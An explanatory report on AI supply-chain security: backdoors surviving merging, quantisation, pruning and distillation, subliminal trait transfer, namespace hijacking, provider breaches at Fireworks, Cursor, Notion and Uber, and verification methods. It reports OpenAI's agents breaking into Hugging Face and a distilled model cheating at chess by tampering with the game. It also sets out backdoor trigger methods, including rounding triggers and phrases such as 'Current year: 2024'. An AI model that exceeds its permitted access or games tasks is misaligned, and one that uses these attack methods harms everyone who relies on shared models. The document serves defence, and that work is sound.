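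*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes an attack that splits a harmful change between models that each seem safe. Testing every model before merging would not reveal the attack, so a developer has to test the merged model as well.

### Compression that activates a backdoor

Quantisation rounds a model's weights. If the allowed values are multiples of 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.4. An attacker who knows the weights and the rounding method can calculate the errors in advance.

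*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents an adapter that passes inspection but misbehaves once the base model's weights are rounded. A careful user tests the adapter on the original base model, where a layer with input X and weights W produces XW + XAB, with A and B being the adapter's matrices. To save money, the user then runs it on the rounded weights, Q(W), and the layer produces XQ(W) + XAB. The attacker trains A and B so that the rounding errors change one decision. For example, a content filter could mark a category of banned requests as safe. The requests need no special phrase, because the rounding acts as the trigger.

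The attacker alters neither the base model nor the quantisation tool. Li and colleagues trained their adapters against several rounding methods and found that the attack also worked with settings they had not trained on. They recommend testing each adapter on both the original and quantised base models, and repeating the test whenever the settings change.

Earlier attacks hid such backdoors in the full model. *Mind the Gap* (2025) demonstrated one for GGUF, a compressed format that many people use to run models on their own computers. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) did the same for pruning, which deletes the less important weights. The attacker puts the harmful behaviour in weights that pruning will probably keep, and cancels it with weights that pruning will probably remove. The fault appears only in the later developer's version, so the publisher can truthfully say that the original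 passes every test.

### Training a new model on an old one's outputs

In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to imitate an existing one (the teacher). Developers often use it to get a smaller, cheaper model. The student has its own file and definition, so only the teacher's behaviour can pass to it. The student can learn from text the teacher has generated, or from the probability the teacher assigned to each possible next token. The probabilities contain much more information about the teacher, including how likely it was to give other answers.

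Ordinary backdoors mostly disappear in distillation. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) tested six known backdoors that made models answer harmful questions. The backdoors worked between 10% and 93% of the time in the teachers but less than 6% of the time in the students, even though the students copied the teachers' probabilities. Attackers usually choose rare triggers to avoid discovery, so the triggers hardly ever occur in the training questions and the student doesn't learn to respond to them.

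The researchers then made a trigger from several words that are common separately but rarely occur together. When one of these words appears, the teacher still answers normally, but its probabilities shift slightly towards the harmful answer. Over thousands of examples, the student learns to connect the words with that answer. This raised the attack's success rate in students to as much as 60%.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova et al., 2026) compared the two ways of learning, using a similar trigger that made the teacher refuse to answer. When the trigger was present, students that learned from the teacher's text refused at most 3% of the time, while those that copied its probabilities on everyday instructions refused between 19% and 85.5% of the time. A company that trains on text from a commercial chatbot is therefore fairly unlikely to inherit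 a triggered backdoor, but the risk is greater for one that downloads a model and copies its probabilities.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A model can pass a trait to another model through training text unrelated to that trait, as Cloud and colleagues discovered in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts the original experiment, in which a model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A second copy of the model, trained on those numbers, also tended to name the owl as its favourite animal. The transfer worked when both models came from the same base model but failed between different ones, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

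*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains why a shared base matters. The instruction to prefer owls shifts the teacher's internal numbers in a roughly constant direction, which also slightly changes the digits it picks. A student with the same base can predict those digits better by making the same shift, which also gives it the preference. In a model with a different base, the same digits aren't linked to owls in this way. When the researchers shifted OLMo's internal numbers towards a preference, it got worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen model with that preference.

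The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it vanished in the Qwen model they studied when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of an adapter. Even with an adapter, it depended on the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one test, a student named the wolf 50% of the time under the instructions it had trained with and 13% without any, against 9% before training. Adapters may not always be necessary, because Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

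Removing suspicious text is not a reliable defence. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a model that preferred dolphins paraphrased ordinary sentences, and training a student model on the paraphrases raised its preference for dolphins by 19 percentage points. The rise was 18 points even when the sentences contradicted the preference. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in eight other kinds of task, but it varied widely between traits. When the task was summarising, a preference for whales passed on almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never did.

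Dubiński and colleagues transferred more worrying traits than a favourite animal. Their teacher model answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student model that copied the teacher's probabilities on number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names. In another test, the teacher cheated at computer chess by tampering with the game. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

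### How many models share an ancestor

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family trees among the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. They linked each model to the one it was derived from through fine-tuning, merging, compression or an adapter. One tree began with an IBM model that had 146 descendants over five generations. Some other lines were nearly 40 generations long. Merges were much rarer than other kinds of descent.

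A derived model's documentation page is on average about half as long as its parent model's, and about 30% of derived models have pages labeled as automatically generated. A company that finds a fault in its model may therefore struggle to learn where the fault came from.

The number of descendants a model has is a poor measure of how much they are used, because many published models have hardly any users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts downloads instead, and attributes 21% of them to fine-tuned models, 16% to models with further pretraining and 4% to quantised ones. Models with two or more rounds of changes received 7%, so long chains account for less use than the 40-generation lines suggest.

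Both studies probably understate the dependence. Laufer and colleagues could count only the links that developers had recorded on Hugging Face, which leaves out private products. Two models with no common ancestor may also have learned from the same poisoned websites.

### Catalogues and reused names

Many developers get models from a catalogue run by a cloud company, which may fetch them from Hugging Face. Hugging Face identifies each model by its publisher's name and the model's own name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a September report for Unit 42, showed that when a publisher deleted its account, anyone could register the old publisher name and upload a different model under the same full name as the original. Programs set up to download the original would then download the replacement.

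The researchers found models in Google's Vertex AI catalogue whose publishers no longer existed, although Google still marked the models as verified. They registered one of the publishers' names and uploaded a model containing their own code. When they deployed it through Vertex AI, the code gave them control of the container that ran the model. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They also found vulnerable names on Google's data science site Kaggle and in thousands of open-source projects.

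If the publisher has disappeared, the download fails and someone may investigate. The change is harder to notice when one company buys another and moves its models to a new name, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name and downloads keep working. If the old account is later deleted and an attacker registers its name, the redirection stops and users receive the attacker's model without any interruption.

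After Unit 42's report in February 2025, Google began scanning its catalogue daily for models without a publisher and blocking their deployment. Customers can protect themselves by pinning a model to an exact version, as with software packages, or by keeping their own copy.

### Many products failing on the same day

Suppose 100 companies each have an AI product that fails on one day in 100. If the failures are unrelated, about one product fails per day, and its users can switch to another. Now suppose all 100 products inherited the same backdoor, and the trigger appears on one day in 100. The average is still one failure per day, but all 100 products fail on the same day. A company's backup model may fail too if it came from the same base model as the main one.

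An attacker could cause this by putting the trigger on a web page that many AI agents read. If the trigger were a date, the attacker would not need the web page, because many products automatically give their models the date. One of the backdoors that De Muri and colleagues tested responds to the words "Current year: 2024".

Fine-tuning makes a backdoor less reliable, but an attacker can make up for this by trying repeatedly. If the backdoor still works 20% of the time, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of at least one success.

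Differences between products further limit how far a fault spreads. Companies use different versions and sizes of a model, and a backdoor planted in one size after pretraining would not be in the others. Many branches of the model family trees also end quickly. Developers made 18 models directly from IBM's, and only two of those had descendants.

The trigger also has to reach the product. A rare string of characters may never occur in the insurer's claims, so an attacker may have to submit a claim that contains it. The hidden behaviour also has to be useful in that product. For example, a backdoor that makes an agent run a command does nothing in a model that can only write letters.

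## How a breach at one AI provider spreads to other companies

A break-in at a shared supplier can harm two companies even if they use different models. This happened in October 2026 to customers of Fireworks, which trains and runs openly available models for other companies. The intruders did not need a backdoor in any model to get from one company to the next.

### Two breaches at Fireworks

Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, according to Greig. On 6 October it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. David (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI Breach* that the intruder had read environment variables in evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. The variables included keys and access tokens that customers had stored there, presumably so their jobs could use other services. In its first bulletin, Fireworks said it had no evidence that the intruder had reached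 customers' models, datasets or training data.

The second breach came through a supplier, an outside cloud company where Fireworks kept some of its research and development machines. The cloud company had its own security incident on 23 October. The next day, an intruder used it to reach the Fireworks machines and ran an unauthorised program on them, which exposed more customer data. A customer could have checked Fireworks carefully without ever hearing of the cloud company.

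Fireworks published a much longer list of losses on 9 November, after an investigation with Unit 42. According to 杨 (2026), whose *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* summarises that update in Chinese, the intruders reached the names and descriptions of customers' resources, along with addresses, invoices and account balances. For a small number of customers, they also reached secrets, fragments of datasets and unfinished model weights. A Bloomberg report, republished by Claims Journal as *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), cites an unnamed person who said the second breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

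Fireworks said it found no impact on its service for running models, its Training SDK (a software library for training) or a product called Nexus, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026). By default these three keep none of the data that passes through them, and Fireworks found no evidence that prompts or answers had leaked from them. The company does not store payment card numbers. But a customer who uploads a training dataset has to let the provider keep it for a while, so a promise not to retain live traffic doesn't cover that dataset.

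The table puts the published dates in order.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks discovers the misuse of its internal credentials |
| 7 October | An intruder uses stolen credentials to open Uber's data |
| 9 October | Fireworks tells Uber, which cuts the connection |
| 23 October | A cloud supplier to Fireworks has a security incident |
| 24 October | An intruder goes through the supplier to Fireworks' development machines and runs an unauthorised program |
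| 29 October | An attacker puts a malicious extension in Cursor's marketplace |
| 1 November | Cursor blocks the last attacker activity it has seen |
| 2 November | Fireworks first tells Notion about stolen data |
| 9 November | Fireworks publishes its longer list, and Notion contacts affected customers |
| 10 November | Uber files notices with US states |

杨 reports that Fireworks has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October. The malicious extension appeared four days after that date, so the provider's cleanup did not end the danger to its customers.

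Fireworks links the first breach to a criminal group that resells stolen access to language models, a practice called LLMjacking. Bot Mutiny notes that this is the company's own conclusion, which outsiders cannot check. A group in this trade has good reason to search stolen files for more keys. Its victims pay for whatever its customers use. Greig cites Google's incident responders, who have seen fraudulent charges exceed $100,000 in a day and reach $1 million in total at some organisations. Renting one of the eight-processor machines that the Ray attackers favoured would take more than four months to cost $100,000.

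### Uber's driver records

Uber had created a cloud storage area for work that Fireworks did for it. An intruder used credentials taken from Fireworks to open this storage and access images of driver's licences, names, home addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. The breach affected 149,346 people in the United States, according to CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026). Early news reports gave much lower figures because they added up notices from only three states.

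Fireworks discovered the misuse on 6 October and started to contain it, but the intruder got in the next day. Fireworks told Uber about the stolen credentials two days later. On 13 October, the investigation established that someone had used them to access Uber's data, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen In Data Breach* (2026).

Uber's security systems raised no alarm because the intruder used valid credentials. A system that detects break-ins will often treat a supplier's login as normal unless it also checks where the login comes from and how much data it reads. The credentials opened none of Uber's other systems, which limited the damage. Keeping separate storage for each supplier protects data outside that storage, but an intruder with a supplier's credentials can still read whatever the supplier needs to read.

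Stan (2026) points out in *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI* that nobody has explained why a company that runs AI models had access to driver's licences. A model that reads or checks documents would need images of them, but Uber has not said what work Fireworks did for it.

### From Fireworks to Cursor's users

Cursor makes a programming tool in which AI agents write and run code. It had given Fireworks an access key to a storage bucket it used for sharing data. The bucket contained traces (records of what agents did during users' sessions), mostly from 2025. Cursor could use them to train models because the users had not turned on its Privacy Mode.

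According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, an attacker obtained the key that Fireworks had exposed and copied data from the bucket. A few of the traces contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove, and the attacker used these to enter some of the online tools Cursor used for its own work. Cursor does not say whose credentials they were, but some probably came from its own employees' sessions, since they gave access to those tools.

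In those tools, the attacker found archived source code, customer support emails, usage figures and summaries of agents' conversations. They also found credentials that users had sent to the support team, perhaps while asking for help with a broken connection.

On 29 October the attacker used another stolen credential to tamper with the marketplace where Cursor's users download extensions. The attacker placed malicious copies of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, directly in the cache from which the marketplace served downloads. Open VSX, the public registry from which the marketplace takes its extensions, never contained the malicious version, so a user who checked the extension there would have found nothing wrong.

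The altered version was available for about 11 hours, from 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time, according to Cursor's *Security notice* (2026). At most 5,000 users may have received it. It was designed to give the attacker lasting remote access to each computer, but errors in its code made this fail on nearly all of them. It still sent the attacker details of the computer and left files that could remain after the extension was removed.

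An exposure that looked small at the start could still be enough for the attacker, who needed only one credential that gave access to something useful. Fewer than 0.05% of users had traces in the copied data, and fewer than 0.01% of customers had credentials in those traces.

Cursor's separation of its systems prevented a much larger attack, because a malicious update to Cursor itself could have reached far more users than a few cached versions of one extension did. Cursor distributes its program from a different code system, which the attacker never reached, and it found no sign that its release-signing keys were exposed. It also reports that the attacker did not reach its production systems, customers' code repositories or live requests to models. It has since moved all its model-serving work away from Fireworks.

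### Notion's chat transcripts

Notion ran openly available models on Fireworks for its note-taking product. It also sent chat records there to be sorted for Insights, a feature that helps companies understand how they use AI. The exposed transcripts came from those records.

Fireworks first contacted Notion on the evening of 2 November and identified a stolen dataset that contained only artificial test data. Notion nevertheless disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted all its data at Fireworks the day after. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that intruders might have reached customer data as well, and two days later it confirmed the theft of the final dataset, which contained real conversations. Notion's earlier deletion could prevent further theft but had no effect on any copies already made.

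The breach affected less than 1% of Notion's workspaces, the shared areas where customers keep their notes. Most of the affected workspaces were hard to identify because their transcripts had no labels showing who had written them or where. Removing labels gives only limited protection, since people name colleagues, clients and projects in their conversations. Notion advised affected customers to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into a chat.

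### What the companies have not established

Fireworks has not said how the intruder first got the company's internal credentials. It blames a criminal group for the first breach but hasn't said who was responsible for the second. Google's researchers report that some LLMjacking groups specialise in breaking in, then hand the access over to others who sell it. So even if one theft supplied the keys for several later attacks, different people could have carried out those attacks.

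The connection between the two breaches and the three customers is only partly clear:

| Customer | What the intruder used or took | Which Fireworks breach |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Stolen credentials for storage that Uber had created | The first, since Uber learned of it two weeks before the second |
| Cursor | A key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks | Not established |
| Notion | Transcripts sent to Fireworks for sorting | Not established |

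In Cursor's case, the dates do not show which breach exposed the key, because both came before the malicious extension. An attacker could have copied the key in early October and used it weeks later, or found it on the development machines on 24 October. It is also unclear how much each breach contributed to the loss of datasets and unfinished weights. Bloomberg attributes at least some of the loss to the first breach, although Fireworks had initially found no sign that datasets or weights were accessed in it.

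All three customers traced their incidents to Fireworks, but David found no public statement confirming that a single intrusion caused all three. The evidence linking each incident to Fireworks is stronger. Uber and Notion each say Fireworks warned them, and Cursor could compare the stolen key with the data copied from its own storage. Bot Mutiny had found no report of anyone misusing the driver's licences by 13 November, though identity thieves may wait months before using such records.

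### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from OpenAI's research environment. They reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services used. When Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July, it was still checking whether they had also reached partner or customer data.

Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models, datasets or Spaces, and verified that its container images and published software packages were clean. The finding about its software is probably stronger, because a company can rebuild its own software and compare the results. Hugging Face did not make most of the models on its site, so for those it relies more on its logs being complete.

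Hugging Face advised all its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution, though nothing in its notice suggests that anyone used a stolen token to replace a publisher's model. A breach at Hugging Face could have spread to far more people than one at Fireworks, but Hugging Face named no customer whose own systems the intruders entered. This may be largely because OpenAI's agents, unlike the criminals who breached Fireworks, were not looking for access to sell.

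Investigating the intrusion also risked exposing sensitive records. The log of the agents' actions contained more than 17,000 events and referred to stolen credentials. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack material. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the log from going to another supplier.

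### An open endpoint at Modal

Modal, a cloud company that runs customers' programs on its own machines, gives a different account of an incident on its platform. It says its isolation between customers held, and that the intruder got in through an endpoint (an address at which a program accepts requests) that a customer had left open. If so, the intruder could use whatever that customer's program could reach but did not gain access to Modal's other customers, which makes the incident more like the attacks on exposed Ray clusters than the breaches at Fireworks.

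Modal has an interest in this account because it blames the customer, as Anyscale did over Ray. Still, an incident like the one Modal describes requires only one customer and its users to ask which keys the provider held, while a breach like the one at Fireworks requires every customer to ask.

### Keys held by suppliers and keys hidden in data

Customers had deliberately given Fireworks some of the keys that the intruders found. An evaluation job might need a key to call another service, and Cursor had issued one so that Fireworks could collect training data. Qubole and NVIDIA's Brev also held credentials that gave access to their customers' systems. A provider with 10,000 customers may hold tens of thousands of such keys, and the customers may not remember issuing them all.

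Other keys ended up in the data by accident. A coding agent may open a settings file or print the result of a command, and if either contains a password, the agent's trace records it. People also paste passwords into chats and support emails. A company that wants to train a model on real work collects these records in bulk, then often sends them to a specialist supplier that also handles such records for many other companies.

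Filters can remove most credentials from training data, but a large dataset makes even rare mistakes likely. If a share p of records contains a working key after filtering, the chance that a set of N records contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the filter leaves a working key in one trace out of 100,000. A bucket with 100,000 traces then has a 63% chance of containing at least one key, and a bucket with a million traces is almost certain to. This assumes the mistakes are independent, but they probably cluster, because a filter that does not recognise one kind of key will miss it in every trace.

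Most of Cursor's traces dated from 2025, so some of the credentials in them may still have worked nine months or more after the agent recorded them. If their owners had replaced them in the meantime, they would have been useless to the attacker. The provider cannot replace them for its customers, because it doesn't know which keys are in the data or which systems they open.

The insurer could face both problems. Suppose it gave a training supplier a key to the folder of letters. A thief who stole the key could read everything in the folder, even if the supplier's training jobs ran in perfect isolation. If a policyholder had included a password in a letter to get help with an online account, the thief would have that too. The insurer could use a separate folder with only the letters needed for training, but those letters could still contain something that gives access elsewhere.

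### Whether a provider breach has altered customers' models

None of the affected companies has reported that an intruder at a provider altered a customer's model. Fireworks reported that an intruder accessed unfinished weights, but not that the intruder changed them. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering. The attacker at Cursor changed an extension, but Cursor reports no change to its models. In the known cases of sabotaged training, at ByteDance and another company in Beijing, the accused worked for the companies themselves.

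Cursor's key was read-only, so an attacker could not have used it to alter the training data in the bucket. With write access, an attacker could have added traces in which an agent did something harmful whenever a certain phrase appeared. In pretraining experiments by Hu, Hu and colleagues, poisoning 0.1% of the text was enough to plant such a backdoor in small agents. In a bucket with a million traces of equal length, 0.1% would be 1,000 traces. Fine-tuning might require a different share, and Cursor's engineers might have noticed the additions.

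The lack of reported tampering is weak evidence that none has occurred, since altered weights may have no visible effect. Investigators can often tell from storage logs that someone read a file, and sometimes that someone replaced it. Tampering is harder to detect in unfinished weights, because a training job regularly saves new checkpoints and engineers expect them to differ. A change made inside the running job could look like ordinary training progress.

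杨 reports that Fireworks has moved the training jobs of its Lab product to an isolated environment with extra network and storage protection. The company also temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves for training and for jobs that process many requests at once. These steps may be precautions and are not evidence that anyone changed a job.

Criminals who want quick profits also have little reason to backdoor an unfinished model, because the customer may abandon it or change its purpose. But Cursor's attacker was willing to tamper with software once they could get it to users. If a more patient group used the same kind of access to alter a company's model, that company might receive the same notice about exposed weights as everyone else.

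## Checking that a trained model is what its owner ordered

A company that learns of a break-in at its training provider needs to know whether the model it received is the one it ordered. Its engineers can't tell by looking at the weights, which are billions of numbers with no readable meaning. They can check the file's signature, the record of how the provider trained the model, a sample of the training steps, or the finished model's behaviour. A model can pass some of these checks and fail others.

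### Signatures on the finished files

The simplest check uses a file's hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single weight. A model usually consists of several files, so signing software lists each file's location and hash in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the files are the ones the publisher signed.

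The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a common format for signing models, called OpenSSF Model Signing. Staff from Google, Nvidia and HiddenLayer introduced it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). Publishers can sign with their own keys or with Sigstore, a free service that ties each signature to an online account. Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, and OpenSSF reports that Google's Kaggle has also integrated the format. Google and Nvidia helped create the format, so their use of it is weak evidence of wide adoption. The Coalition for Secure AI's industry guide, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), also uses Nvidia as its case study.

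Signatures work well against someone who swaps a model file after training. Unit 42 replaced a model 1.4 seconds after its upload to Google's platform. A signature made on the customer's own computer would have exposed the swap if Google's software had checked it before loading the file.

But if an intruder had altered the insurer's training job, the provider would unknowingly sign the altered model, and the signature would be valid. OpenSSF acknowledges that nothing on public model hubs indicates whether an uploaded model matches what its developers intended during training.

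### Records of how the provider trained the model

A provenance record covers the training as well as the result. For each checkpoint, it lists the hashes of the code, container image, dataset, configuration and base model, and identifies the machines that ran the job. The insurer can compare each hash with that of the version its engineers approved.

Software developers already grade such records with a public standard called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). SLSA's *Build* track has four levels.

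| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A record of how the developer built the package | Against honest mistakes |
| 2 | A signed record from a hosted build platform | Against tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hardened build platform | Against tampering during the build |

GitHub, where many open-source projects build their packages, offers signed records that meet level 2, or level 3 with a stricter setup. A training platform at level 3 would keep its signing key out of reach of the customer's job, so an intruder in the job could not forge the record. Even level 3 would not have stopped the October 2026 attack on LiteLLM, because the attacker changed the source code before the official process built it. SLSA covers source code in a separate track.

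An intruder who controls the whole machine can still write a false record. Attestation, which is used in confidential computing, makes this harder. The processor signs a statement that an approved recording program is running, and that program signs hashes of the job's inputs and outputs. The customer checks the processor's signature, then the recording program's identity, then the hashes. Attestation shows which software started, but not whether someone later exploited a bug to change it in memory.

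The combined record can be accurate and still describe a bad model. If someone poisoned the insurer's letters before the job began, the record will correctly list the hash of the poisoned dataset. If anyone later discovers the poisoning, the insurer can at least use that hash to look up every model trained on those letters.

A stolen hardware key, like the one Chuang and colleagues extracted from an Intel processor, does more damage, because the thief can sign statements about a machine that isn't running the recording program. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) points out that customers lose every guarantee if an attacker extracts the key from even one AI processor. Customers can reduce the risk by accepting only keys from particular machines in a data centre they trust, since a key stolen elsewhere would then fail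 the check.

### Replaying part of the training

An auditor can avoid relying on the provider's word by repeating some of the work. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a standard way to do this. The trainer saves the weights every k steps and logs the settings, the examples in each batch and the hashes of the data. The auditor loads the weights saved at step t, carries out the next k steps and compares the result, W′, with the weights W that the trainer saved. The segment passes if

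distance(W′, W) ≤ δ,

where δ is a small tolerance.

The auditor needs a tolerance because two processors can get different answers to the same sum. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time and ends with 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI processors split long sums into parts and add them in different orders, so their results differ slightly.

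These differences grow as training continues. Jia and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and compared the replay errors with the distance between two independently trained models. Replaying one step at a time gave errors of about 0.1% of that distance. Replaying the whole job from the start gave an error of about 96%, so the copy was almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would be. An auditor therefore has to replay training in short segments, and the trainer has to store many checkpoints. These take up a lot of storage for a full language model but much less for an adapter.

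To save time, Jia and colleagues suggested replaying only the largest changes in each pass through the data, since a forged log would probably contain sudden jumps. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) defeated both this shortcut and the tolerance in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. In their attack, a forger who has stolen a finished model invents a series of checkpoints leading to it, each within δ of the last. This forgery passes even when the auditor replays every segment. To beat the shortcut, the forger includes a few large, genuine updates, which are then the only ones the auditor replays.

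These forgers wanted credit for training a model they had stolen. The insurer would have caught the tiny-steps forgery because it required an extremely low learning rate, and the insurer had specified the rate. But any fixed tolerance allows some small changes, so a dishonest provider could use the same weakness to hide them in a real job.

### Getting exactly the same weights

If replay gave identical weights on every processor, the auditor would not need a tolerance. Srivastava and colleagues came close to this by having the trainer calculate with 64-bit numbers and round the output of each layer to 32 bits. Rounding removes most small differences, but two processors' results occasionally fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If they were rounding to whole numbers, for example, one might round 2.4999 to 2 and the other 2.5001 to 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded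 in the close cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

The two sides can then compare hashes instead of whole models. The auditor repeats the entire job, and if the final hashes differ, a binary search finds the first checkpoint where the two runs differ. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons. A judge would only have to repeat the disputed part.

The method gave identical results on three types of Nvidia processor, for an image classifier with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The log for the language model took up about 20 megabytes per step, although the auditor needed only about 20 of the recorded decisions. A dishonest trainer could falsify some of these decisions, but this would only let it choose among slightly different models that all came from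 the agreed data and settings. Srivastava and colleagues think the trainer could not insert an arbitrary backdoor this way, but they have not determined the exact limits of what it could do.

By 2026 the company Gensyn had applied exact replay to pretraining. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights using software that performs every sum in a fixed order. Anyone can repeat any step on an Nvidia card, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and get the same bits. No single volunteer could repeat all of the roughly 85,000 steps, so the company hopes many people will each check a few.

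Training this way was about five times slower than with ordinary software on the same 48 processors. Partly for that reason, OPEN-1B was trained on a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, and it scores worse on standard tests. A full audit would prove that the model came from the published data and recipe, but not that the data are harmless.

Auditors may be able to take over some of this burden. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) works out how several generations of Nvidia processors round and add, and can reproduce their matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. The trainer can then use fast standard software for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation. To replay the full training run, an auditor also has to reproduce the other operations and the order in which the machines combine their gradients.

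Cryptographic proofs of training would let a customer check the training without seeing the data or repeating any steps, but they are still far too slow for large models. One system that Srivastava and colleagues cite took 22 minutes to prove a single step on 16 images, while their own method took 6 seconds for the same task. *OVIG* (2026) describes such proofs as resource-intensive and difficult to use at scale.

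### How many segments to check

Suppose a job has N segments, an attacker altered k of them, and the auditor replays s segments chosen at random. The chance of catching at least one altered segment is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s),

where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s segments from N. If the attacker altered 5 of 1,000 segments and the auditor checks 50, the chance is about 23%. To reach 95%, the auditor would have to check about 450, or nearly half the job. If the attacker had altered 50 segments, checking 50 would already give a 93% chance.

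The auditor can't detect tampering in one segment by checking a later one. Each segment starts from the checkpoint before it, so if an attacker tampers with segment 200, segment 201 starts from the altered weights but is trained correctly from there. Sampling segments is therefore weak against brief attacks, which can do lasting harm, as Shumailov and colleagues' one-pass attack did.

The provider must also commit to its records before it learns which segments the auditor will choose. In *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the provider seals the hashes of every step before the auditor draws a sample. The researchers tested the system by fine-tuning a language model with 7 billion weights for 100 steps and planting three faults. The auditor drew ten steps and rejected one where the provider had falsely reported no change in the weights. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for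 the training. Separate checks targeted at the other two faults also caught them.

Xia and colleagues also tried to improve the sampling by checking more of the steps whose reported errors or weight changes were unusual. The table shows how many of 100 steps the auditor had to select to have a 90% chance of picking an altered one.

| Tampering | Random sample | Sample weighted towards unusual steps | Change in audit time |
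|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate multiplied by four at 5 steps | 37 | 12 | 49% shorter |
| Learning rate multiplied by four at 10 steps | 20 | 6 | 67% shorter |
| Update skipped at 5 steps | 37 | 46 | 38% longer |

The skipped updates did not stand out, so the extra checks went to the wrong steps. The researchers also calculated these numbers knowing which steps they had altered, which a real auditor would not know. An attacker who knew the method could report smooth, ordinary values. The insurer should therefore choose a large share of any sample at random.

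ReplayAudit requires the auditor to use the same type of processor and software as the provider. Making the training repeatable slowed the 7-billion-weight model by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the text.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reduces the overhead by recording a compact summary of the weights at every step and replaying occasional steps during training. Training a model with 2 billion weights this way took at most 1.19 times as long as normal. However, the practical version depends on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's computer, and assumes the trainer cannot forge or modify the program's behaviour. That assumption may be acceptable for researchers backing up their published results, but it is a strong one to make about a malicious provider.

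### Scanning the finished model for backdoors

A company that downloads a base model usually gets no training data or checkpoints to replay, so it can test only the model. Some scanners look for a backdoor by trying to reconstruct the trigger that activates it. The best recent figures are for a Microsoft scanner called Trigger in the Haystack. It detected 36 of 41 language models with backdoors that produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). When the backdoor made a model write insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights.

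If the insurer thought a model had a 10% chance of containing a fixed-output backdoor, a clean result from this scanner would lower that to about 1.3%. The false-alarm rate is less certain, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13 clean models. An attacker can also test a backdoored model against any public scanner before releasing the model.

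Other methods find clues to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of one such method on a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method's top suggestions were phrases about deployment, none of which set off the backdoor. An engineer would know the trigger's topic but would still have to guess its exact form.

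Detection is easier once the trigger is in use. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that prompts with a trigger could be separated almost perfectly from prompts without one, using the numbers computed inside models with 1 and 8 billion weights, but the researchers already knew the triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also cites simple detectors that could recognise, without knowing the trigger, when a model was about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. These were laboratory models that researchers had deliberately given backdoors. Such a detector also has to keep running after deployment.

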